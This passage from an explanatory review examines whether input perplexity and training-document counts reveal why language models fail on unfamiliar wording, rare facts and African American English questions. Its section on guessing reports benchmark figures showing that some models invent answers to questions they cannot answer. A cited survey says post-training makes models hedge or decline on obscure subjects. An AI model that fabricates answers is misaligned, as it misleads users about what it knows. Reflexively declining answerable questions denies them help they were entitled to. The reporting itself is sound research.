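The second model gives each term token about 55 times as much probability as the first, yet the perplexity of the whole note is only 18% lower. Bits per byte has the same weakness, and would fall only from 0.74 to 0.67 for a 450-byte note. A change of 0.21 nats per ordinary token would move the average as much as the improvement on all five term tokens, and a slightly different writing style could easily cause such a change. A hospital that tracked only the average could therefore mistake a change in note-taking habits for a change in how well the model predicts medical terms.

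Rare tokens also contribute little to perplexity in real corpora. *MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured the perplexity of an early Llama model on the Pile, grouping tokens by frequency. Perplexity was about 4 for the common tokens that make up 80% of the text, 14 for the next 15%, and 16 for the rarest 5%. On these figures, the rarest group contributes only about 8% of the total surprisal.

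Scoring the terms separately avoids the dilution. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, automated this for scientific papers. Their program extracts key terms from the papers and cuts sentences off just before one of those terms. One prompt about reinforcement learning ends with "the use of an Experience", and the model should continue with "Replay". The score is the rank of the correct token in the model's list of candidates. If a term has several tokens, the program supplies the correct earlier tokens before testing each one, then averages the ranks.

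Sharma and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B further on papers from different subjects, then tested them on artificial intelligence. Their term scores had a correlation of 0.97 with results on a reference test written by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Perplexity on papers from the field tracked those results less closely. When they trained one model on 12 subjects in sequence, perplexity showed no clear relation to the reference test. Across six base models compared on economics, perplexity tracked the reference test, but it gave no reliable signal for the chat versions.

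The comparison is somewhat biased toward the term scores. The reference test used the same sentence-completion format as the term scores, and Claude wrote it around keywords that the program had extracted, whereas perplexity was measured on a different set of papers. A second reference test, built by hand from a textbook, also correlated closely with the term scores (0.99), but it covered only six models and one subject. The results support scoring terms separately, but the advantage over perplexity is probably smaller than these correlations suggest.

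### Paloma: 546 domains and six training corpora

Before Paloma (Perplexity Analysis for Language Model Assessment), researchers usually reported perplexity on a single mixture of held-out text. Paloma contains about 124 million tokens from 16 sources. Magnusson and colleagues divided these sources into 546 domains using labels such as forum name or academic field.

| Purpose | Sources | Domains |
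|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets and training corpora | C4, mC4-en, Falcon RefinedWeb, Dolma, RedPajama, WikiText-103, Penn Treebank | 18 |
| Narrow domains | Academic papers by field, Wikipedia by topic, large websites, Reddit forums, programming languages | 515 |
| Differences between dialects | Tweets classified as African American or White-aligned English | 2 |
| Fringe communities | Gab, 4chan, and forums of the "manosphere", a group of masculinist movements | 11 |

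To test how training data affects fit, Magnusson and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each. The models shared a tokenizer and training method and differed only in their training corpus. Three were trained only on filtered Common Crawl pages (C4, mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb). The other three were trained on the Pile, RedPajama or Dolma, which add curated material such as academic papers, books and code. Because all six were evaluated on the same texts, the entropy of those texts cannot explain the differences in the models' perplexity.

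The models trained only on Common Crawl had extremely high perplexity on a few domains. The C4 model's perplexity was 391,171 on the arXiv papers in RedPajama. Its tokenizer has roughly 50,000 tokens, so a model that assigned them all equal probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. In nats per token, the C4 model's cross-entropy was 12.9, against 10.8 for the uniform model. The text's entropy can't exceed the uniform model's cross-entropy, so at least 2.1 nats per token of the C4 model's cross-entropy must come from mismatch. The true amount is probably far larger, because the models trained on curated material did not have such high perplexity on these domains.

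The C4 model scored only 14 on peS2o, a collection of academic papers in Dolma that overlaps with the arXiv papers. Unlike the peS2o papers, RedPajama's arXiv papers are LaTeX source files full of typesetting commands, which Magnusson and colleagues suggest web-page filtering may have removed entirely from the training data. The huge arXiv figure therefore reflects mostly a mismatch in notation between the training and test text, and is weak evidence about the model's grasp of science. Perplexity also spiked on programming languages. On Max, a language for making music, the Falcon RefinedWeb model scored 21,652 and the mC4-en model 1,409.

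Magnusson and colleagues also ordered the domains by their median perplexity across the six models, as a rough measure of how difficult each domain is for any model. Some models stayed at a nearly constant distance from the median. The models trained only on Common Crawl often had much higher perplexity than the median on particular domains, which suggests gaps in their training data. The model trained on the Pile was well below the median on some academic fields and programming languages, probably because the Pile contains text of those kinds.

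Longer training on a narrow corpus sometimes raised perplexity. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, perplexity rose on 65 domains for the C4 model and on 43 for the mC4-en model. For the other four models together, it rose in only six cases. The mC4-en model got worse on one domain that discussed dating and sexuality, perhaps because filters had removed pages containing words common in such discussions.

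These experiments are strong evidence that unfamiliar text raises perplexity, but they compare several models on the same text rather than one deployed model on several texts. They also provide little evidence about whether higher perplexity leads to worse answers. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the six models by perplexity on each source and by accuracy on eight benchmarks. For HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.83 to 0.94, depending on the source. With so few models, most of this variation could be noise. The benchmark rankings were also unstable, with an average correlation of only 0.51 between successive saved copies of the models.

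Researchers still use Paloma, but sometimes combine its scores differently. Magnusson and colleagues often averaged perplexities across the domains of a source, so one extreme domain could dominate the average. Even if the C4 model had scored close to zero on the other six RedPajama domains, its average would have been about 56,000. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) instead averages bits per byte over the 16 sources, at a fixed context of 4,096 tokens. Because bits per byte is logarithmic, extreme values have less influence on the average. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses seven of the sources and reports both perplexity and bits per byte.

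### Frequent tokens dominate the total

Magnusson and colleagues also broke total surprisal down by token type, meaning each distinct entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. They measured Pythia 7B, an open model, on text from large websites. Frequent types had lower surprisal on average but contributed far more to the total, and 5% of the types accounted for about half of all surprisal.

A model with lower average perplexity can therefore still predict many rarer words worse. Pythia 7B had lower perplexity than the smaller Pythia 1B on every domain, but Pythia 1B predicted some token types better. The share of such types ranged from 8.5% for the website text to 32.1% for the tweets in African American and White-aligned English. Most were rare, though in one collection they included the pronoun "I".

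Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, updated this finding with a controlled experiment. They trained small models on the same educational web text with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, and added up the surprisals within each word to make the results comparable. The 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly 75% of the total surprisal. Moving from the smallest vocabulary to the largest lowered overall cross-entropy from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but raised average surprisal on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.2 to 13.4 nats. The typical probability of a rare word therefore fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. They found the same pattern in a model about five times as large.

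The choice of tokens to count can change which of two models looks better. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. A model that used it had slightly worse bits per byte than one with an ordinary tokenizer, but leaving out three types of token put it ahead by 0.02 bits per byte.

A token may have high surprisal because the model is unfamiliar with that kind of text or because the token is inherently hard to predict. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, trained a small model further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its surprisal on individual tokens of held-out text. Surprisal stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. Lin and colleagues think the tokens whose surprisal stayed high are probably inherently unpredictable, since extensive training on similar text did not make them easier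 to predict.

Lin and colleagues decided which tokens were worth learning by calculating each token's excess loss, which is its surprisal under the model being trained minus its surprisal under a reference model trained on high-quality mathematical text. The same method could help to interpret domain text. If "anuria" has a surprisal of 8 nats under a general model and 3 under a medical one, the excess of 5 nats suggests that the general model is unfamiliar with medical text. If a patient's age has a surprisal of 4 nats under both, the age was hard to predict even for a model familiar with the domain.

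### Whether the difference falls on the right tokens

Comparing two versions of a text that differ in only a few words removes most of the difference in content, but the changed words may not cause the whole difference in perplexity. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one or a few tokens. They called the differing tokens pivotal.

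One pair consists of the ambiguous sentence "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" and an unambiguous version with "who had a green chair". The correct prompt contains both sentences and correctly labels each as ambiguous or unambiguous. The incorrect prompt swaps the sentences but keeps the labels in place. A model passes if it gives the correct prompt lower perplexity. Prins and colleagues then matched the tokens in the two prompts and calculated how much of the difference in perplexity came from the pivotal ones.

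Two measures describe how much of the change comes from the pivotal tokens. The plain proportion is the sum of the absolute changes on those tokens divided by the total change. It is 1 if they account for all of the change and 0 if they account for none, but it does not reflect whether the changes favour the correct prompt. The normalised proportion takes direction into account and subtracts the median share of all tokens from the average share of a pivotal token. It is close to 0 if the pivotal tokens matter no more than a typical token.

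The experiments covered four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and five tasks. As a check, one task used strings of nonsense words, one of which contained a single real word. That word caused most of the difference, as it should. In the other tasks, pivotal tokens had more influence than others, but no model behaved fully as expected. Pivotal tokens mattered most in the ambiguity task, where they sometimes explained the entire shift. They explained at most half of it in two grammar tasks, one of which was choosing between "herself" and "himself" after a woman's name. In the stereotype task, full stops at the ends of sentences also contributed.

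Prins and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and the plain proportion. Models could reliably choose the correct prompt even when much of the difference in perplexity lay elsewhere, which the researchers take as a sign that the models rely on other cues. Some of the spread may have another explanation, because replacing one word can legitimately change the surprisal of later words. For example, a full stop may become less likely if the altered sentence seems unfinished.

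Even so, the study gives a good reason to record surprisal for each token when comparing two wordings of a request. When a technical term replaces a common word, part of any rise in total surprisal may come from the surrounding words, and the total does not show how much comes from the term itself.

### Surprising science

Expert text can have high perplexity because it contains a new idea. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of more than 2 million paper abstracts under five open models. They used only papers published after each model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. In one abstract about glass, the beginning of the word "distortions" had a probability of about 2 in a million under Llama 3 8B, or 13 nats of surprisal. The word is common, but here it introduced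 an unusual method of analysis.

A panel of 11 scientists named papers they considered surprising or unsurprising. The surprising papers had a mean perplexity of 13.20 under Llama 3 8B, and the unsurprising ones had a mean of 9.14, almost exactly the average for research articles. Papers linked to the journal *Nature*'s 2024 list of influential scientists averaged 12.25. To check that the difference did not come from word choice alone, Zhang and Evans replaced a growing share of the words in abstracts with synonyms, and perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation.

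The result shows that a paper can have high perplexity even when the model has learned the field, because a model that had learned the earlier literature perfectly would still give low probability to a discovery that contradicted it. But perplexity does not distinguish important discoveries from mistakes. Retracted research articles averaged 12.09, well above the average for ordinary articles. In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. In the arts and humanities, they were more common in the least prestigious journals but less common in the most prestigious.

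The relationships are also weak for individual papers. Average reviewer ratings at computer science conferences rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03 for some models. Zhang and Evans did not ask the models questions about the papers, so they did not test whether a surprising abstract leads to worse answers.

### Stand-in models

All of these measurements need the model's probabilities for input tokens, which commercial providers often do not return. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, a document for users of the company's AI chips, describes log probabilities for generated tokens as part of OpenAI's standard interface and log probabilities for prompt tokens as an extension. Input perplexity can be computed only from the log probabilities for prompt tokens.

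A user reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, that the company's reasoning models, including GPT-5, return no log probabilities at all. OpenAI's older base models could return them for a prompt, but *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last of these. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a setting that returns log probabilities for the tokens Gemini generates. A newer Google interface lacks this setting, according to the user report *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

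Models with downloadable weights do not have this limitation. vLLM, a widely used program for running them, can return the log probability of every prompt token, and *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, a page on its forum, lists calculating perplexity among the uses. People who want to measure input perplexity for a closed model therefore usually have to score the text with an open model instead.

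Zhang and Evans's results offer some support for this practice. The open models they tested ranked scientific abstracts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 for every pair of models. A stand-in may therefore reproduce another model's ranking within a single kind of text. But such close agreement also suggests that the ranking mostly reflects properties of the abstracts, or gaps that all the models share, and reveals little about any one model's training data.

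Paloma shows how badly a stand-in model could mislead when its training corpus differs from the deployed model's. The C4 model would assign high perplexity to almost any LaTeX document, even if the deployed model had been trained on millions of them. A stand-in trained on plenty of LaTeX could instead assign low perplexity to a document that is unfamiliar to the deployed model.

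## Counting training documents: why rare facts are missed

Perplexity is only indirect evidence of what a model's training text contained, and the perplexity of a stand-in model is even less direct. Where developers have published the training text, researchers can count the documents that link the subject of a question to its answer. Accuracy rises substantially with this count. The question alone is a poor guide to the count because it normally names only the subject.

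### Linking questions to documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with entity linking, in which a program matches names in a text to entries in a database of people, places and things, so "Alighieri" and "Dante" count as the same man. The procedure has four steps.

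1. Run the linking program over the training text and store, for each entity, a list of the documents that mention it.
2. Run it over each question and its accepted answers to find the answer entity and the subject. If the question names several entities, take the one that appears most often alongside the answer.
3. Count the documents that mention both.
4. Group the questions by count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and calculate a model's accuracy in each group.

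The first step covered 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections and took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The questions came from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. The counts are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

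Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. Without any background text, the largest model in the open BLOOM family, which has 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. It was also over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

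Kandpal and colleagues also tried two simpler counts, the number of documents that mention the subject and the number that mention the answer. Both correlated with accuracy across the whole set of questions. Neither did among questions with fewer than five documents that mention both, which suggests that having more text about a person does not help if almost none of it contains the fact in question.

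### Scarcity or difficulty

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder by measuring how well people answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, scoring each annotator against four others. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The accuracy of GPT-Neo, another open model family, followed the same pattern when it received the correct paragraph along with the question. These results rule out reading difficulty as the reason models miss rare facts, but a fact could still be hard to memorise for reasons unrelated to its frequency, such as a confusing name.

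Retraining addresses that objection because it changes the training text but not the questions. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group and deleted every document linked to them, which removed about 30% of C4. A second model, trained on the remainder, did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It also had 30% fewer training steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall.

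The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because the original model had already answered most of them wrongly. The experiment is good evidence that models learn common facts from the documents containing them. It does not show how many more documents a model would need to learn a rare fact.

Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The paper gives two inconsistent estimates of the model size at which this trend would reach human accuracy, a quadrillion parameters in the introduction and more than a quintillion in the analysis. Even the lower estimate is over 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the extrapolation is a poor forecast for later models with different designs and training data.

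### Indirect mentions

Text often refers to people and things without using their full names. An article on the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo" or "the team". A search for the full name misses both, and a search for "Buffalo" also returns pages about the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks, entity linking and coreference resolution, which works out what words such as "his" and "the team" refer to. They labelled all of English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on it, with up to 1 billion parameters. For any fact, they can look up the relevant passages a model was trained on and when in training each was used.

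When the search used the labels, an AI judge found that at least 97% of the retrieved passages mentioned the intended entity, however many passages the search returned. That share fell to 84% for a search on exact names, and to 27% for one that ignored capitalization and included aliases. Counts based on plain string matching can therefore be much too high or much too low.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the models on PopQA, which Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. It contains about 14,000 questions, mostly on little-known subjects. The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than the count for either one alone, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common substitute when the training text can't be searched. The models reached 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4%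 on PopQA as a whole. Adding parameters helped with facts found in at least 100 passages but did little for rarer ones. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so that last result may not hold at larger sizes.

Frequency only partly explained which facts the model learned. Gottesman and colleagues compared copies of the 1-billion-parameter model saved every 20,000 training steps. Between copies, the model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages and lost 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. For facts that appeared in more than 10 passages, the model was more likely to answer correctly when more of the passages gave both names explicitly. The difference was largest for the most frequent facts. Nobody has rewritten the passages to test whether explicit names cause better learning.

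### Facts that a model has read but cannot recall

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, sorted TriviaQA questions by whether the training text contained the answer. They used Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile. For each question, a program retrieved training documents that contained both the key terms and an accepted answer, and a second language model judged whether any of up to 100 of them was sufficient to answer the question. If none was, the program tried the ten passages closest in meaning to the question. A question counted as "answerable" if at least one document was sufficient. Human annotators agreed with the judging model in 82.8% of cases.

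The test set had 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. Pythia correctly answered only 31% of the answerable questions, so most of its failures were on facts in its training text. Kusuma and colleagues also examined an earlier rule of thumb, which labels a question unanswerable unless the model answers it correctly every time. Of the questions labelled unanswerable by this rule, 94.7% had an answer in the training text.

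Putting a relevant training document into the prompt recovered many of the missed facts. Retrieval alone raised the share of answerable questions that Pythia got right from 31% to 41%. Adding a trained filter for irrelevant documents and training the model to answer from the documents it received raised the share to 55%. The full system improved substantially on questions with few matching training documents. A document matched if it contained all the keywords of the question, whether or not it contained the answer, so this count is looser than the one Kandpal and colleagues used.

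Supplied text may also influence a model's answers less when the facts are well documented in its training text. Gottesman and colleagues put false statements in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked their model to complete the original sentence. The model adopted the false answer most readily when its training text had rarely linked the subject with the true answer. This suggests that a model could still give the old threshold for the amended tax rule, if that threshold was much discussed, even when the prompt states the new one. However, the experiment used a small model with no instruction tuning.

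### How training loses rare facts

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), covers rare languages and dialects, little-documented cultures, specialised subjects, and facts that are very recent or from poorly digitised periods. In one medical study it cites, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the relevant symptoms and signs. The survey places the causes of such failures at four stages.

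| Stage | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Rare facts cause few adjustments to the network, and later text can overwrite them. A generic guess is often enough to keep the loss low. |
| Internal representation | The tokenizer breaks rare names into fragments. The network stores more features than it has dimensions, and rare features suffer most from the overlap. |
| Post-training | Rewards for safe and correct answers teach the model to hedge or decline when the subject is obscure. |
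| Producing the answer | Common sampling methods discard improbable tokens, which may include the right one. |

If each document that states a fact produces an adjustment of similar size, a fact stated in 10 documents gets a thousandth of the reinforcement of one stated in 10,000. As an example of a generic guess, Badhe and colleagues describe a model that learns to call someone born in 18th-century France a peasant. That guess is probably right about a person picked at random from that population, but it is wrong about most of the people anyone would ask about.

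The last two stages cannot explain the steep curves in the document counts. BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the LMEnt models had no reward-based post-training, and Kandpal and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so sampling could not have discarded the right one. That leaves pre-training and internal representation. The counting studies do little to separate these two, because a name that is rare in the training text is also more likely to be split into fragments.

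### Where counting falls short

Most commercial developers keep their training text secret. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues estimated the document counts from a public collection of web pages, scaled up to the presumed size of the original. This approach has some support, because the rank correlations between the counts for TriviaQA questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 across the five collections they searched. Large collections therefore put common trivia in roughly the same order. But most TriviaQA questions are about facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents. The correlations are probably weaker for subjects such as a hospital's drug protocol or a village's dialect words, which a collection may cover only if it includes a particular website.

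Zero counts are also a problem. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no matching documents because the most likely explanation was a failure of the linking program, so their curves cover rare facts but not absent ones. Kusuma and colleagues searched more thoroughly to identify absent facts, but their search could still miss a document that expresses the answer in unexpected words.

Document counts also do not measure how well a model handles rewording, and topic frequency does not explain why knowledge of some topics is more robust to rewording than knowledge of others.

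### Unfamiliar wording and missing facts

A model may give a wrong answer because it misread an unusual message, or because it never learned the fact. Input perplexity is much more sensitive to unusual wording than to a missing fact.

The questions "In what city was the painter Claude Monet born?" and "In what city was the painter Martin Keller born?" are both fluent and use the same construction, but Keller is an invented minor artist whose birthplace no training document gives. A third version asks about Monet in non-standard spelling: "In wot city woz the painter Claude Monet born?" The values below are invented and given in nats, with each word and the question mark counted as one token.

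| Part of the question | Monet | Keller | Monet, respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what city was the painter | 14.0 | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| First name | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Surname | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| born? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total surprisal | 18.1 | 25.5 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity | 6.1 | 12.8 | 21.3 |
| Answer in the training text | yes | no | yes |

The two standard questions are identical up to the name, so their surprisals are too, and the whole difference in perplexity comes from the name. "Claude" after "painter" makes "Monet" almost certain, while "Keller" is one of thousands of surnames that could follow "Martin". A warning system that flagged the highest perplexity would pick the respelled question, which the model may well answer correctly. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging that question would not flag the one about Keller either.

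High surprisal on a name is only weak evidence that the subject is obscure. Suppose two training collections each contain 20 documents about Keller. In one, several documents say where he was born, and in the other, all 20 are exhibition reviews that never mention it. Models trained on the two collections would assign his name about the same surprisal, but only the first could have learned his birthplace. At best, a name's surprisal reflects how often the name appears, which is close to the subject-only count that Kandpal and colleagues found useless for questions with fewer than five documents linking subject and answer. They did not measure perplexity, so this is an inference from their counts.

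Some obscure people also have very ordinary names. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding documents for questions about rare subjects, contrasts simple names such as Pope John XIX with unusual spellings such as "Ern Noskó". A model could predict the pope's name easily because many popes were called John, yet have learned almost nothing about him. The first few letters of a famous person's unusual name may be harder to predict, even if the name appeared thousands of times in the training text.

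The probability of the answer hardly helped to detect missing facts in Pythia, though a model that lacks a fact might be expected to be less sure of its answer. Kusuma and colleagues found that the probabilities Pythia gave to its own answers had nearly the same distribution for answerable and unanswerable questions. Pythia is an older model that was not trained to admit ignorance, and it also failed on most of the answerable questions, so the distributions may have been similar partly because it was guessing in both cases.

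### How often models guess

A model that lacks a fact can say so or make something up. A benchmark from an independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures how often models make something up. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 open-answer questions. They cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

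wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions that the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions. For a model with 68% accuracy, that would be 16% of all questions.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%, both at a high effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy at the time, 68%, but the firm's other figures imply that it guessed at most of what it didn't know, with a rate of roughly 70%.

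Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no answer or only a partial one to the remaining 37% or so. Plain accuracy gives no credit for refusals, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions, which is roughly 70% of the 32% it failed to get right.

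When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The benchmark does not count training documents either, so its results don't show whether a missed fact was absent from the training text or present but not retained. In both cases, responses vary greatly between models. If asked where Martin Keller was born, a model with a rate of 4% would probably answer that it doesn't know, while one with a rate of 70% would more likely name a city.

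## The same question in standard and non-standard dialect

If a model gives Monet's birthplace correctly when asked in standard English but wrongly when asked in another dialect, the wording probably caused the error, since the model has learned the fact. Pairs of texts that say the same thing in two dialects are therefore the cleanest test of whether mismatch with the training text causes failure, because only the wording changes.

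### Tweets without a counterpart

Early measurements compared separate sets of text in each dialect, not two versions of the same question. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) measured the perplexity of Gopher, a family of DeepMind models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on two sets of tweets, one aligned with African American English and the other with white American English. Perplexity was higher on the African American set at every model size. Larger models predicted both sets better, but the improvement was roughly the same for each, so the gap did not close.

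The tweets came from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which sorted them using their locations, census data and a statistical model of their words. It did not match tweets by meaning. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark that reuses the collection, gives an example from each set. One tweet, entirely in capitals, is about paying someone's phone bill, and the other is about a home workout programme. They differ in topic and typography as well as dialect, so their intrinsic entropy probably differs too, and that difference would persist at every model size. A dialect mismatch would produce a gap like Gopher's, but differences in topic could also explain part of it.

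### ReDial: 1,216 questions in two dialects

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, built ReDial, a set of questions that each appear in both standard English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They took 1,216 questions from seven existing benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite them. They asked the speakers to sound natural while keeping every number, condition and technical detail. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the programming questions.

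Other AAVE speakers then checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential information. The team also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to look for further mistakes, but did not reject any rewrite based on its output alone. Faulty rewrites went back to the annotators until every rewrite passed.

Between September and December 2024, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models on both versions. With no special instructions, the average pass rate was 0.597 on the standard questions and 0.529 on the AAVE ones, a relative drop of about 11%. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. Among OpenAI's models, o1, which reasons at length before answering, had the smallest drop, from 0.892 to 0.866.

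GPT-4o's pass rate across all four kinds of task fell from 0.832 in standard English to 0.716 in AAVE. The 240 planning questions, on which it fell from 0.783 to 0.312, account for about four-fifths of the answers it lost. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, its pass rate on the AAVE planning questions recovered to 0.662. Extra reasoning could therefore repair much of the original loss, so the model had not simply failed to understand the dialect. Asking models to restate the question in standard English before answering also helped, but their pass rate on AAVE questions remained below that on the standard ones.

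Perplexity also rose. The values below are averages over the questions, and the last two columns give the fall in pass rate.

| Model | Perplexity, SAE | Perplexity, AAVE | Ratio | Loss, direct question | Loss, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 5.9 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 7.1 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 0.046 | 0.067 |

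All three models had higher perplexity on the AAVE versions of the questions and answered them less accurately. However, the size of the rise in perplexity had no consistent relation to the size of the drop in accuracy. The model with the smallest rise in perplexity had the largest drop in accuracy with direct questions, but the smallest with step-by-step reasoning. Three models are too few to establish either pattern.

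### Typos that match the perplexity of AAVE

If higher perplexity fully explained the drop in correct answers, any other change that raised perplexity by the same amount should cause an equal drop. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing, deleting and adding characters and words in the standard questions, in increasing amounts, until the altered questions had higher perplexity than the AAVE versions. They recorded each model's perplexity and pass rate at every level.

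Damaging the questions lowered pass rates, as expected. But where the damaged questions and the AAVE questions had similar perplexity, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on the AAVE questions. Phi-3-Mini, the smallest of the three models, did not show this pattern.

This is strong evidence that input perplexity does not capture everything that affects the answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that difficulty in processing the text cannot be the only reason for the losses, but this relies on average perplexity measuring that difficulty well, which is doubtful. Suppose a typo adds 10 nats of surprisal. Raising the perplexity of a 100-token question from 9.4 to 17.5 takes about 62 additional nats, or roughly six typos, which can leave the rest of the question intact. A dialect rewrite can spread the same total over dozens of verbs, negations and connecting words. Two texts with the same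 average perplexity may therefore obscure very different amounts of the task.

Examples of the errors support this reading. Programming questions in ReDial specify a name for the function the model must write. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and missed the instruction about the name. Tests that call the function by its required name would then fail even if the algorithm were correct. In mathematics, phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'" led models to misread the relation between two quantities.

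Lin and colleagues found that the five tokens that best distinguished the AAVE questions from the standard ones were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". Some of these are ordinary words. "Up", for example, appears in phrases such as "wrap it up", which replaced "encode the answer" in one rewrite. Every word of that phrase is common, so its surprisal might be low even though it obscures a technical instruction. The more of these markers a question contained, the worse GPT-4o performed, with a correlation of −0.32. For 12 grammatical features from the linguistic literature, such as "finna", the correlation was −0.26. Both correlations are too weak to predict which individual questions a model will get wrong.

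### Newer models and a wider set of controls

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) rebuilt ReDial as 1,200 questions, removing duplicates and correcting errors, and tested newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 91.1% of the standard questions and 88.0% of the AAVE ones when it reasoned step by step, and 63.3% and 59.6% when it did not. Across eight models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was higher on the standard questions in all 16 comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The questions and format differ from the original study's, so these figures do not show whether the gap has narrowed since 2024.

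Yang also measured the surprisal of the questions under nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Surprisal averaged 0.56 nats per token higher for AAVE than for the matching standard text, a perplexity ratio of e^0.56, or about 1.75. For individual models the gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, or ratios of 1.60 to 1.93. As with Gopher, the gap did not depend on model size. Unlike in the Gopher comparison, the paired texts had the same meaning, so differences in topic cannot explain the gap.

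To test whether AAVE was worse than other unusual input, Yang also altered the standard questions in several other ways and translated them into six languages. The next table shows the perplexity ratios (medians over question pairs and models) and the losses in accuracy. Yang reports the losses for noise and translation as a single range.

| Version of the question | Perplexity relative to SAE | Accuracy lost (points) |
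|---|---|---|
| AAVE | 1.65 | 3.09 |
| 15% of characters dropped | 2.06 | 0.04 to 1.23 |
| Characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 1.58 | 0.04 to 1.23 |
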